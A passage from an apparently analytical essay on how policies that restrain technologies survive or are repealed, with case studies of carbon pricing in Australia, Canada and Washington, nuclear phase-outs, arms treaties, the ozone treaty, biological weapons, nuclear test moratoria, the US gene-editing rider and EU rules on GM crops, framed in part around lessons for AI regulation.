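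After a law passes, it seems to need a small group that keeps watching it when everyone else has stopped. Patashnik argues that activists have to be broadly happy with a law because they will monitor how officials carry it out. Dentists have played this role for fluoridation. Motorcycle helmet laws had majority support but few such defenders, while their opponents never lost interest.

But advocates can't choose when the public stops paying attention. A technology that keeps causing accidents or taking jobs will stay in the news, and each new story gives both sides a reason to reopen the law. Reopening it could lead to a stricter rule as easily as a repeal. These studies show only that a policy on a subject that stays in the news is less likely to remain unchanged.

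### Rules that go out of date

All these studies measure what governments do to policies, but a new technology can also make a rule irrelevant without any vote. Suppose a rule has a 2% yearly risk of repeal and, separately, a 10% yearly risk (a figure invented for illustration) that the technology makes it irrelevant. After ten years, the rule has an 82% chance of still being law but only a 28% chance of being both law and relevant, mostly because of the risk that the studies don't measure.

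The studies' timescales are also poorly suited to AI, which can change greatly within a year. Ragusa measured time in two-year Congresses and found that the risk of repeal was greatest about ten years after enactment. Nobody knows whether an AI law would reach that point sooner because the technology changes faster, or whether the risk depends mainly on elections, which are no more frequent than before. Freitas-Groff had too few referendums on any one subject to say whether rules on new technology follow the general pattern.

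A rule on a fast-changing technology also needs regular updates, and each update gives opponents another chance to weaken it. Policymakers can avoid that fight by leaving an outdated rule alone, but the rule would then count as persisting in these data even if it no longer restrained anyone.

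## How restraint policies were undone

Repeal statistics show which laws are most at risk, but not how they are undone. A party can campaign against a cost that voters notice, as happened with carbon taxes in Australia and Canada. A shortage or an accident can change what the public wants, as has happened repeatedly with nuclear power. Some policies, including most arms treaties, legally allow a single leader to withdraw.

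### Australia's carbon price

In July 2012, Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price, which charged the largest emitters for each tonne of greenhouse gas they released. Power companies passed much of the cost on to households. The prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised before the 2010 election not to bring in a carbon tax. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned on both the higher power prices and the broken promise, and won the election of September 2013.

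The repeal still failed twice in the Senate, where a small party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer held crucial votes. Palmer had agreed to support repeal if the government kept important renewable energy laws (Donald, 2014, *Australian carbon tax repeal fails after surprise vote*). His senators then held out for amendments requiring energy companies to pass their savings on to customers. The repeal passed on 17 July 2014 by 39 votes to 32. The carbon price was then A$25.40 a tonne. It was due to become a trading scheme linked to the European Union's a year later, according to Equal Times (2014).

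Economists at the Australian National University estimated that the carbon price had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes in two years, a reduction few voters could have noticed. *Carbon tax finally repealed*, in Sustainability Matters, reports that Abbott promised repeal would save the average household A$550 a year. After the repeal, households also kept the tax cuts and pension increases that Labor had introduced to compensate them, and lost only a further tax cut planned for 2015.

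The expectation of repeal may have reduced investment before the vote. IEEE Spectrum's *Australia Repeals Carbon Tax as Renewable Energy Industry Stagnates* (2014) reports that investment in large renewable projects was $37.5 million in the first half of 2014, compared with $2.52 billion in all of 2013. Investors were also worried about the separate renewable energy target, so doubts about the carbon price can't explain the whole drop. But the drop fits an argument in *The Quest for Durability*, a study of climate policy, that companies need to believe a policy will last before they stop fighting it and start adapting.

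### Canada's rebate

Canada tried to give voters a reason to defend its carbon price. From 2019, in provinces without an adequate system of their own, the federal government charged for the carbon in fuels such as petrol and natural gas and returned most of the money to households. The payment depended on province and family size, not fuel use, so a family that burned less fuel paid less in carbon charges but received the same payment.

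Canada's last quarterly carbon rebate, in April 2025, paid a family of four in Alberta up to C$456. At about 18 cents a litre, that would cover the carbon charge on about 2,500 litres of petrol, although the family also paid the charge on gas for heating.

Most households received more in rebates than they paid in Canada's carbon tax, but whether they were better off overall is less clear. In *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?*, Shiell (2025) cites estimates by Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer that at least 80% of households came out ahead in cash, but only 40% were better off once the officer included the policy's wider effects on incomes. Shiell reworked the figures and found that at least half of households gained in four of the eight affected provinces in 2024–25. Yet in a January 2024 poll that Shiell cites, only 24% of respondents believed that most people got back at least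 as much as they paid.

Many recipients of Canada's carbon rebate didn't know they were getting it. At first it was a credit on one adult's income tax return. In 2022 it became a quarterly bank deposit, but its name, the Climate Action Incentive Payment, didn't include the word "rebate", and banks often labelled it "federal payment" or "EFT Canada". Some banks said the government's preferred name was too long for their 15-character limit. In CTV News' *Ottawa to force banks to call carbon rebate a carbon rebate*, environment minister Steven Guilbeault admitted that the government had assumed people knew about it. Meanwhile, drivers saw the price of petrol every time they filled up, and the carbon charge rose every April.

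The government renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate in early 2024. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the share of people in eligible provinces who were certain they had received it rose from 43% to 50%, according to Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish?* (2024). Only 9% of those satisfied with their rebate wanted to abolish the tax, compared with about three-quarters of those who thought they paid more than they got back. People who already disliked the tax may have been readier to believe they were losing money, so this gap may not show that a better-known rebate would have saved the policy.

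An experiment from the policy's first year supports the second explanation. Researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In the fourth survey, they showed half of 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock-up of their own tax return that prominently displayed their true rebate. Those people raised their estimates of the rebate, but their support for carbon pricing did not change. They also became less likely to believe that the rebate covered their costs, and most of that shift came from Conservatives.

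Switzerland returns carbon tax revenue to the public as a discount on health insurance, but only 12% of people there knew the money was returned. When researchers told people about the discount, support for the existing tax rose modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but support for a higher tax did not.

Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada’s Climate Plan Advertising Campaign Public Opinion Research* (2025) describes focus groups in which an advertising claim made the policy seem unfair. Participants heard that eight in ten households got back more than they spent, and some wondered what happened to the other two.

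The poor labelling was a mistake, but correcting it earlier would probably not have been enough. Party loyalty mattered more. In March 2024, 75% of likely Conservative voters wanted to abolish the tax, compared with 10% of likely Liberal voters. The cost of living had also become most Canadians' main concern, and support for carbon pricing fell from 65% in December 2021 to 46% in October 2023, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians' Awareness and Understanding*. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate* ranks disinformation first among the causes and cites more than $1 million of fossil fuel advertising on Meta's platforms in 2024. However, most of the fall in support came before those advertisements.

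The Liberal government also undermined its own policy by exempting home heating oil, which people use mainly in the Atlantic provinces. Saskatchewan responded by refusing to collect the charge on home heating, and 54% of Canadians thought the province was right.

The Liberals eventually removed the charge themselves. MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* (2025) reports that Mark Carney's first act as prime minister, on 14 March 2025, was to order an end to it. Regulations set the rate to zero from 1 April. The final rebates started arriving on 22 April, six days before an election that the Liberals won. Parliament removed the charge from the statute only in March 2026. Fear of losing was enough to change the policy without a change of party, as it was for the Texas governor who stopped issuing data centre permits.

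### The price that voters didn't see

Carney kept the separate carbon price for industry, which covers about 40% of Canada's emissions according to C.D. Howe Institute's *One Federation, Many Prices*. In 2024 the Canadian Climate Institute projected that the industrial price would prevent 53 to 90 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2030, compared with 19 to 22 million for the consumer charge (Medicine Hat News' *Industrial carbon price cuts three times the emissions of consumer levy* (2024)).

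The industrial carbon price has since weakened, with far less public argument. Companies that emit less than their limits earn credits, which they can sell to companies that exceed theirs. In December 2025 Alberta loosened its rules, and the market price of a credit there fell as low as C$17 a tonne. The federal government could have imposed its own system but chose not to as a show of co-operation, according to Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026).

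In May 2026 the federal and Alberta governments agreed that Alberta's official carbon price would reach C$115 in 2030 and C$130 in 2035. The previous federal plan was C$170 by 2030. Mondaq's *Future Of Canada's Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* (2026) explains that the deal also sets a minimum price for credits, starting at C$60 in 2030. Michael Bernstein of the policy group Clean Prosperity called the deal modest progress because he doubted that the tougher plan would have worked. The Canadian Climate Institute concluded that the agreement would do little to reduce emissions, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026).

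Hiding the cost from voters therefore helped the industrial price survive, but it also meant that few voters were watching when governments and companies renegotiated the price. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this.

### Why Washington State kept its carbon market

Washington's Climate Commitment Act, passed in 2021, makes large polluters buy permits for their emissions and spends the money on public projects. Critics blamed it for higher petrol prices. In 2024 the hedge fund manager Brian Heywood financed Initiative 2117, a ballot measure to repeal the law and ban the state from pricing carbon. About 62% of voters rejected it (Hu, *Washington voters uphold the state’s pioneering climate law*).

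The same state had voted against *creating* a carbon price in 2016 and 2018. Voters may simply have preferred to leave things as they were, which would fit with how long the results of close referendums last. But by 2024 the law had also raised billions of dollars, and its defenders could point to what the money paid for. The ballot itself included a warning that repeal would reduce funding for transport, clean air and renewable energy. Two months before the vote, the state used some of the money to take $200 off many lower-income households' electricity bills.

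Defenders of Canada's carbon tax might have done better with spending of this kind, because local governments, builders and bus passengers would have had a reason to protect it. Quebec, which has a carbon market and spends the revenue on climate projects, kept its system when the federal government dropped the consumer charge. Neither case is decisive. Washington is strongly Democratic, and its repeal campaign was limited to one referendum, whereas Canada's Conservatives attacked the tax for years.

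### Closing nuclear plants

Supporters of nuclear phase-outs had a different problem, which was that the deadline came decades after the fear that produced it.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot involved eventually phasing it out, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. Parliament dropped that deadline in 1997, and by 2010 the state had forced only two of the country's twelve reactors to close. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. In 2023 it removed the limits on the number and location of reactors, and in 2025 it approved state support for building them.

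A 2003 Belgian law required each of the country's seven reactors to close after 40 years, the last in 2025. Successive governments did too little to replace the electricity the reactors supplied. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a coalition that included the Greens agreed to keep the two newest reactors running for another ten years. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Even so, the law had much of its intended effect, because five of the seven reactors had shut by the end of that year.

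Germany reversed its nuclear power policy twice. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, so that the last would close in the early 2020s. In October 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Five months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Merkel ordered the oldest reactors offline within days. Her party then lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

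Germany's second nuclear exit law survived a bigger shock than the one that ended the first. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government delayed the last three closures by only three and a half months, to 15 April 2023. In a poll that month, 59% of Germans thought the exit was wrong. Merkel's party had voted for the law in 2011, so it could not easily blame its rivals, and the Greens were back in government. The power companies had also accepted €2.4 billion in compensation and planned their businesses around the closures. Friedrich Merz, the conservative who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but restarting reactors that engineers are taking apart would be slow and expensive.

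Economists estimated that Germany's nuclear exit caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal largely replaced the closed reactors.

### Nuclear bans that held

Austria's ban and California's moratorium are older than the German and Belgian laws, and neither made anyone close a working reactor.

| Policy | What it applied to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | New reactors only | Still in force at the start of 2026 |
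| Austria, 1978 | One finished reactor that had never run | Part of the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden, 1980 | Twelve reactors, running or planned | Deadline dropped in 1997, replacement reactors allowed by a 2010 vote |
| Germany, 2002 | 19 working reactors | Weakened in 2010, restored in 2011, completed in 2023 |
| Belgium, 2003 | Seven working reactors | Repealed in 2025 |

In November 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against starting their first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and in 1999 it unanimously put the ban into the constitution. Austria has plenty of hydroelectric power and can import electricity, so keeping the ban has cost it relatively little.

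In June 1976 California's voters rejected strict limits on nuclear power by about two to one. Days earlier, the legislature had passed a milder law that blocks new plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The federal government has since abandoned its planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, so the condition remains unmet, and the law's supporters have only had to prevent a vote to change it.

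In 2022 California's legislature voted to keep Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, open for five years beyond its planned closure in 2025, but left the ban on new plants in place. Closing Diablo Canyon would have removed almost a tenth of the state's electricity during a period of shortages, while hardly anyone was trying to build a new plant.

That explanation doesn't cover Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia, which repealed similar moratoriums in 2016, 2017 and 2022 although no company was about to start building. Legislators there wanted to keep the option open. A ban on something nobody is doing is easy to keep, but also easy to repeal once a few people take an interest.

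Defenders of a phase-out can make reversal less tempting by securing a replacement before the deadline. Germany partly did this by increasing renewables' share of its electricity from about a fifth in 2011 to about half in 2023, which made the last three reactors easier to give up than the first eight. Defenders can also win over the opposition while public concern is high, as happened in Germany after Fukushima. Merkel's party had no part in the 2002 phase-out law and weakened it, but the party voted for the 2011 law and left it in place for its remaining ten years in power.

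### Treaties that one president could leave

Arms control treaties can end without a price rise, a shortage or a change in public opinion. The US Constitution sets out how the president and Senate make a treaty but not how the country leaves one, and presidents have used that gap to withdraw on their own.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The theory was that if neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could block an attack, neither would need to keep adding missiles to overcome the other's defences. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and on 13 December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia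 declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors. That was fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed, but they were meant to defend the whole country, which the treaty had banned.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and its NATO allies eventually agreed. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the US military tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned. This is a weaker example of one leader destroying a working restraint, because the treaty was no longer restraining Russia.

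New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It was set to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, so it could end without either country withdrawing. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The US moratorium on nuclear tests, which no treaty in force requires, has outlasted all three agreements.

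Better inspections might have helped the INF Treaty. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, so the later dispute over cheating depended largely on intelligence that the United States was reluctant to publish. New START's inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic stopped them, and there was no comparable dispute in those years. But the treaty also had an expiry date, which inspections could not change.

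Negotiators can remove an agreement's expiry date later, while support is still strong. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

It is harder to stop a US president from giving notice that the country will leave a treaty. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that warning, and its lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress banned presidents from leaving NATO without approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, but the courts might not enforce the ban.

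Requiring parliament's approval for withdrawal has worked elsewhere. In 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled in February 2017 that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government withdrew its notice the following month. In January 2017 Britain's Supreme Court also required a vote in Parliament before the government could begin leaving the European Union. Parliament approved within weeks, because voters had already chosen to leave in a referendum.

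## How restraint policies lasted

The US moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted since 1992, even though a president could end it alone, just as presidents left the ABM and INF treaties. Four other restraints have also survived changes of government: the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the ban on biological weapons, the US bar on gene-edited babies, and Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. Legal form can't be the main reason they lasted, because the ozone phase-out is a treaty that every country has joined, while the bar on gene-edited babies is a clause that Congress has to renew every year.

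### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays such as hairspray and deodorant.

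The CFC industry responded with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). But in 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. It and other companies then advertised against products that still contained them. Switching was easy because the alternatives cost less.

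A US federal ban on non-essential CFC sprays took effect in October 1978. CFC emissions from sprays had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Consumers, companies and a few local bans had achieved this cut of about two-fifths.

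Public interest then faded. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, helped organise a trade association to resist them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the association was hardly necessary, because the press had turned to other subjects, scientists had lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation.

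In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1986 DuPont backed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of position mainly to profit. Losing the spray market had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and fewer competitors to be able to make them. Customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs, and would not resist much, because the gas was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont also preferred a treaty to a stricter American law that did not apply to its European rivals.

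DuPont said it had followed the science, and its researchers did calculate in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Profit alone doesn't explain the timing, because DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s and stopped funding research on them when the threat of regulation receded. The business case for substitutes depended on that threat, which public alarm over the ozone hole had revived.

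In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Two measures made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later some products containing them, from countries that had not joined. In 1990 they set up a Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China and India joined soon afterwards, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Members have repeatedly strengthened it and have now phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers.

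The phase-out faced a serious challenge in the United States in 1995, just after Republicans took control of Congress, when Tom DeLay, one of their leaders in the House, proposed repealing it. The bill failed. The companies that made and used refrigerants opposed it because they had already paid to convert, a clear case of policy feedback, even though their profits had not always met expectations. For example, electronics firms had started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals, and Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15% of the original uses moved to fluorinated gases.

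Many of those replacement gases, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them too, and in 2020 President Trump signed a law to cut their use in the United States. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all countries met their first targets and that global HFC use peaked in 2023.

Payments to poorer countries are now under strain. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to a July 2026 document from the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat announced that members agreed in November on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

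Scientists can check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23, are still higher than countries report, and members have so far asked only for more data and analysis.

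### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence.

Public anger, mostly about chemicals, contributed to this decision. People objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and to a 1968 nerve gas test in Utah, after which thousands of sheep died. The government reviewed its chemical and biological weapons together and found the biological ones easier to give up. They acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the side that used them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also warned that poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

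The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly 190 have joined. No US president has tried to leave it. In 1990 Congress made it a crime for Americans to develop biological weapons. President Trump, who withdrew from two other arms treaties in his first term, told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention.

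The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly broke it. Around 1973 it began a large new programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson found plausible until he investigated there in the 1990s. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

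The convention therefore remained in force during those years without restraining one of its most important members. It has no inspectors, and a country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for more than six years, but President George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. That objection has some merit, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

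The lack of inspections may have helped the Biological Weapons Convention to last, because a government that wanted to cheat could do so without withdrawing and keep its reputation. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny.

The Biological Weapons Convention has meant more for the United States, because Nixon closed the country's biological weapons programme before any treaty required it. No later administration has found a military reason to reopen the programme, and any that tried would have to defend a weapon most people find repulsive.

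### Nuclear explosions

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such explosions, in milk. From 1958 volunteers in St Louis collected about 300,000 baby teeth so that researchers could measure how much strontium the children had absorbed. In November 1961 tens of thousands of women in American cities demonstrated against nuclear testing.

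These campaigns made testing unpopular but could not stop it on their own. Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests during his 1956 presidential campaign and lost heavily. The nuclear powers paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave both sides a stronger reason to agree. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19, after President Kennedy had promised military leaders an active programme of underground tests.

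The 1963 treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet open-air tests, and most of the public movement faded with it. Testing continued underground, and most of the 1,030 nuclear tests the United States has carried out took place after 1963. Because the treaty removed the fallout that parents worried about while allowing the military most of what it wanted, no later government had much reason to leave, which helps to explain why none tried.

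Congress stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Russia had paused its own. It attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill, with strict limits on any tests afterwards. President George H. W. Bush disliked the moratorium, but a month before an election he signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress cancelled the accelerator the next year, but the moratorium is still in place.

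President Clinton extended the moratorium and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty still has no legal force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 1992 law barred American tests only until another country tested, as India did in 1998. Since then the moratorium has depended on each president's choice. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not conduct any nuclear tests.

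The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted partly because the weapons laboratories no longer need explosions. Clinton gave them a well-funded programme to study ageing warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The laboratories' directors report every year on whether the weapons still work without testing, and so far they have not asked to resume. The people best placed to argue for testing therefore have large budgets that depend on the programme that replaced it. The United States also has more test data than any other country, so if everyone resumed, China, with only 45 known tests, would have more to learn.

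On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would conduct any such test, said the planned work involved no nuclear explosions. President Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly setting off a small nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied.

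The US moratorium has so far survived Trump's order. Preparing a full underground test would take years and require funding from Congress, and politicians from Nevada, where the test would take place, have promised to fight it. But the episode showed how informal the restraint is. A global network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but it can miss very small explosions. An accusation of cheating is therefore hard to disprove, and it gives a president a reason to resume testing.

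### Gene-edited babies in the United States

Editing the genes of an early embryo changes every cell of the resulting person, and that person's children can inherit the changes. In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not develop into babies. That December the US Congress added a condition to the 2016 budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

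The rider blocks clinical trials involving heritable changes to an embryo by forbidding the FDA to spend money on receiving applications for them. Nobody in the United States may legally start a trial of a new treatment of this kind without applying to the agency. Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

This rider has appeared in every annual FDA spending law since, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden and while each party controlled Congress. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that it was also in the spending bill for 2027. It has lasted even though a rider lapses with each spending law, which ought to make it one of the easiest restraints to remove.

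The most serious attempt to remove the rider came in 2019, just after Democrats had won the House. Sanford Bishop, the new chairman of the subcommittee responsible, left it out of the bill. The timing was bad for anyone who wanted to loosen the rules, because six months earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, to worldwide condemnation.

On 4 June the full committee restored the rider with support from both parties, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. Nita Lowey, the Democrat who chaired the committee, objected that the rider rejected all applications regardless of merit. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a breast cancer survivor who carries a harmful mutation, was also uncomfortable with it. But Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Bishop, who had been torn,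 came to see it as a safeguard until the committees that normally write health policy acted. Those committees have not passed a replacement, so the stopgap has lasted more than a decade.

The rider seems to have lasted because Congress has to pass some spending law and usually starts from the previous one. Removing the rider would start an argument about embryos, designer babies and, inevitably, abortion, which few legislators want. Until recently, few people had much to gain from removing it, because the technique was not safe enough to use and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child through IVF by testing their embryos. Strong public opposition can't explain why the rider lasted. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, although 65% thought it would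 go too far if it required testing on human embryos.

The families who lose most from the rider are a small group. It also blocks mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, and in 2025 doctors there reported that eight healthy children had been born through it.

Commercial pressure on the rider is growing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, meant to bring together investors, scientists and interested parents, and names several start-ups considering edited pregnancies. One founder, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics in New York, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says it may be time to reconsider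 the prohibition.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Most genetically modified (GM) crops carry added genes that let them survive weedkiller or kill insects. American farmers started growing them widely in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. European consumers had just learned not to trust official assurances about food when shipments of American GM soya began to arrive.

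Shops reacted faster than governments. In 1998 the British frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and most of its larger rivals followed within about a year. The change cost them little, since they could buy non-GM soya and maize elsewhere and shoppers saw no benefit in the GM versions.

From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops because enough national governments refused to vote for them, although no law had been passed to stop approvals. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block any more until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. After adopting the new rules, the EU resumed approvals in 2004, two years before the WTO ruled that it had caused unjustified delays.

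The end of the moratorium changed little on farms. A company could win approval for a crop and still find no supermarket willing to sell it. In 2012 the German company BASF stopped developing GM crops for Europe and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. A 2015 law let countries ban the growing of GM crops without proving a danger, and 17 countries and four regions quickly did so. Today Europe's farmers grow one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. It covers at most about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in the United States.

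Despite European opposition to GM crops, the EU imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed and does not require labels on meat and milk from animals that eat it. Livestock farmers, who would have lost most from a complete ban, therefore had little reason to fight the restrictions.

Public concern about genetically modified (GM) food in the EU has probably weakened since 2010. In an EU survey that year, 66% of people were worried about GM ingredients in food. In 2019, when people picked their main food concerns from a list, 27% chose GM ingredients. The questions differ too much to measure the change. Even so, the EU's GM rules barely changed in those years, and in 2018 its highest court ruled that they also cover plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

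The first large retreat came on 17 June 2026, when the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to loosen the rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques". These techniques alter a plant's own genes or add genes from plants it could breed with. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. The European Commission says that the law entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and that the existing rules cover these plants until then.

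The law divides the plants into two groups. Plants with a few changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding will count as conventional once regulators have verified them, although their seed bags must carry a label. Plants with larger changes remain under the GM rules, and countries may still ban their cultivation, though some of these plants will undergo a somewhat lighter risk assessment. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that Parliament also insisted on keeping plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides out of the lightly regulated group. The original restrictions have therefore lasted best for the traits that drew the strongest opposition in the 1990s.

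Supporters could promise more directly relevant benefits than in 1998, such as crops that withstand drought, and 30 food and farming organisations declared their support, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Organic farmers, the best-organised defenders of the old rules, had to settle for the seed labels and a ban on the new plants in organic farming. Enforcement had also become harder, because laboratories often cannot tell whether a small mutation came from gene editing or occurred naturally.

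### Which conditions recur

The table compares the five restraints on conditions that might explain why they lasted. The ratings are rough, and several changed over time.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | US nuclear tests | US gene-edited babies | GM crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public feeling | Strong in the mid-1970s and late 1980s | Moderate, mostly about chemical weapons | Strong until 1963, much weaker by 1992 | Mixed and mostly quiet | Strong around 1999, weaker later |
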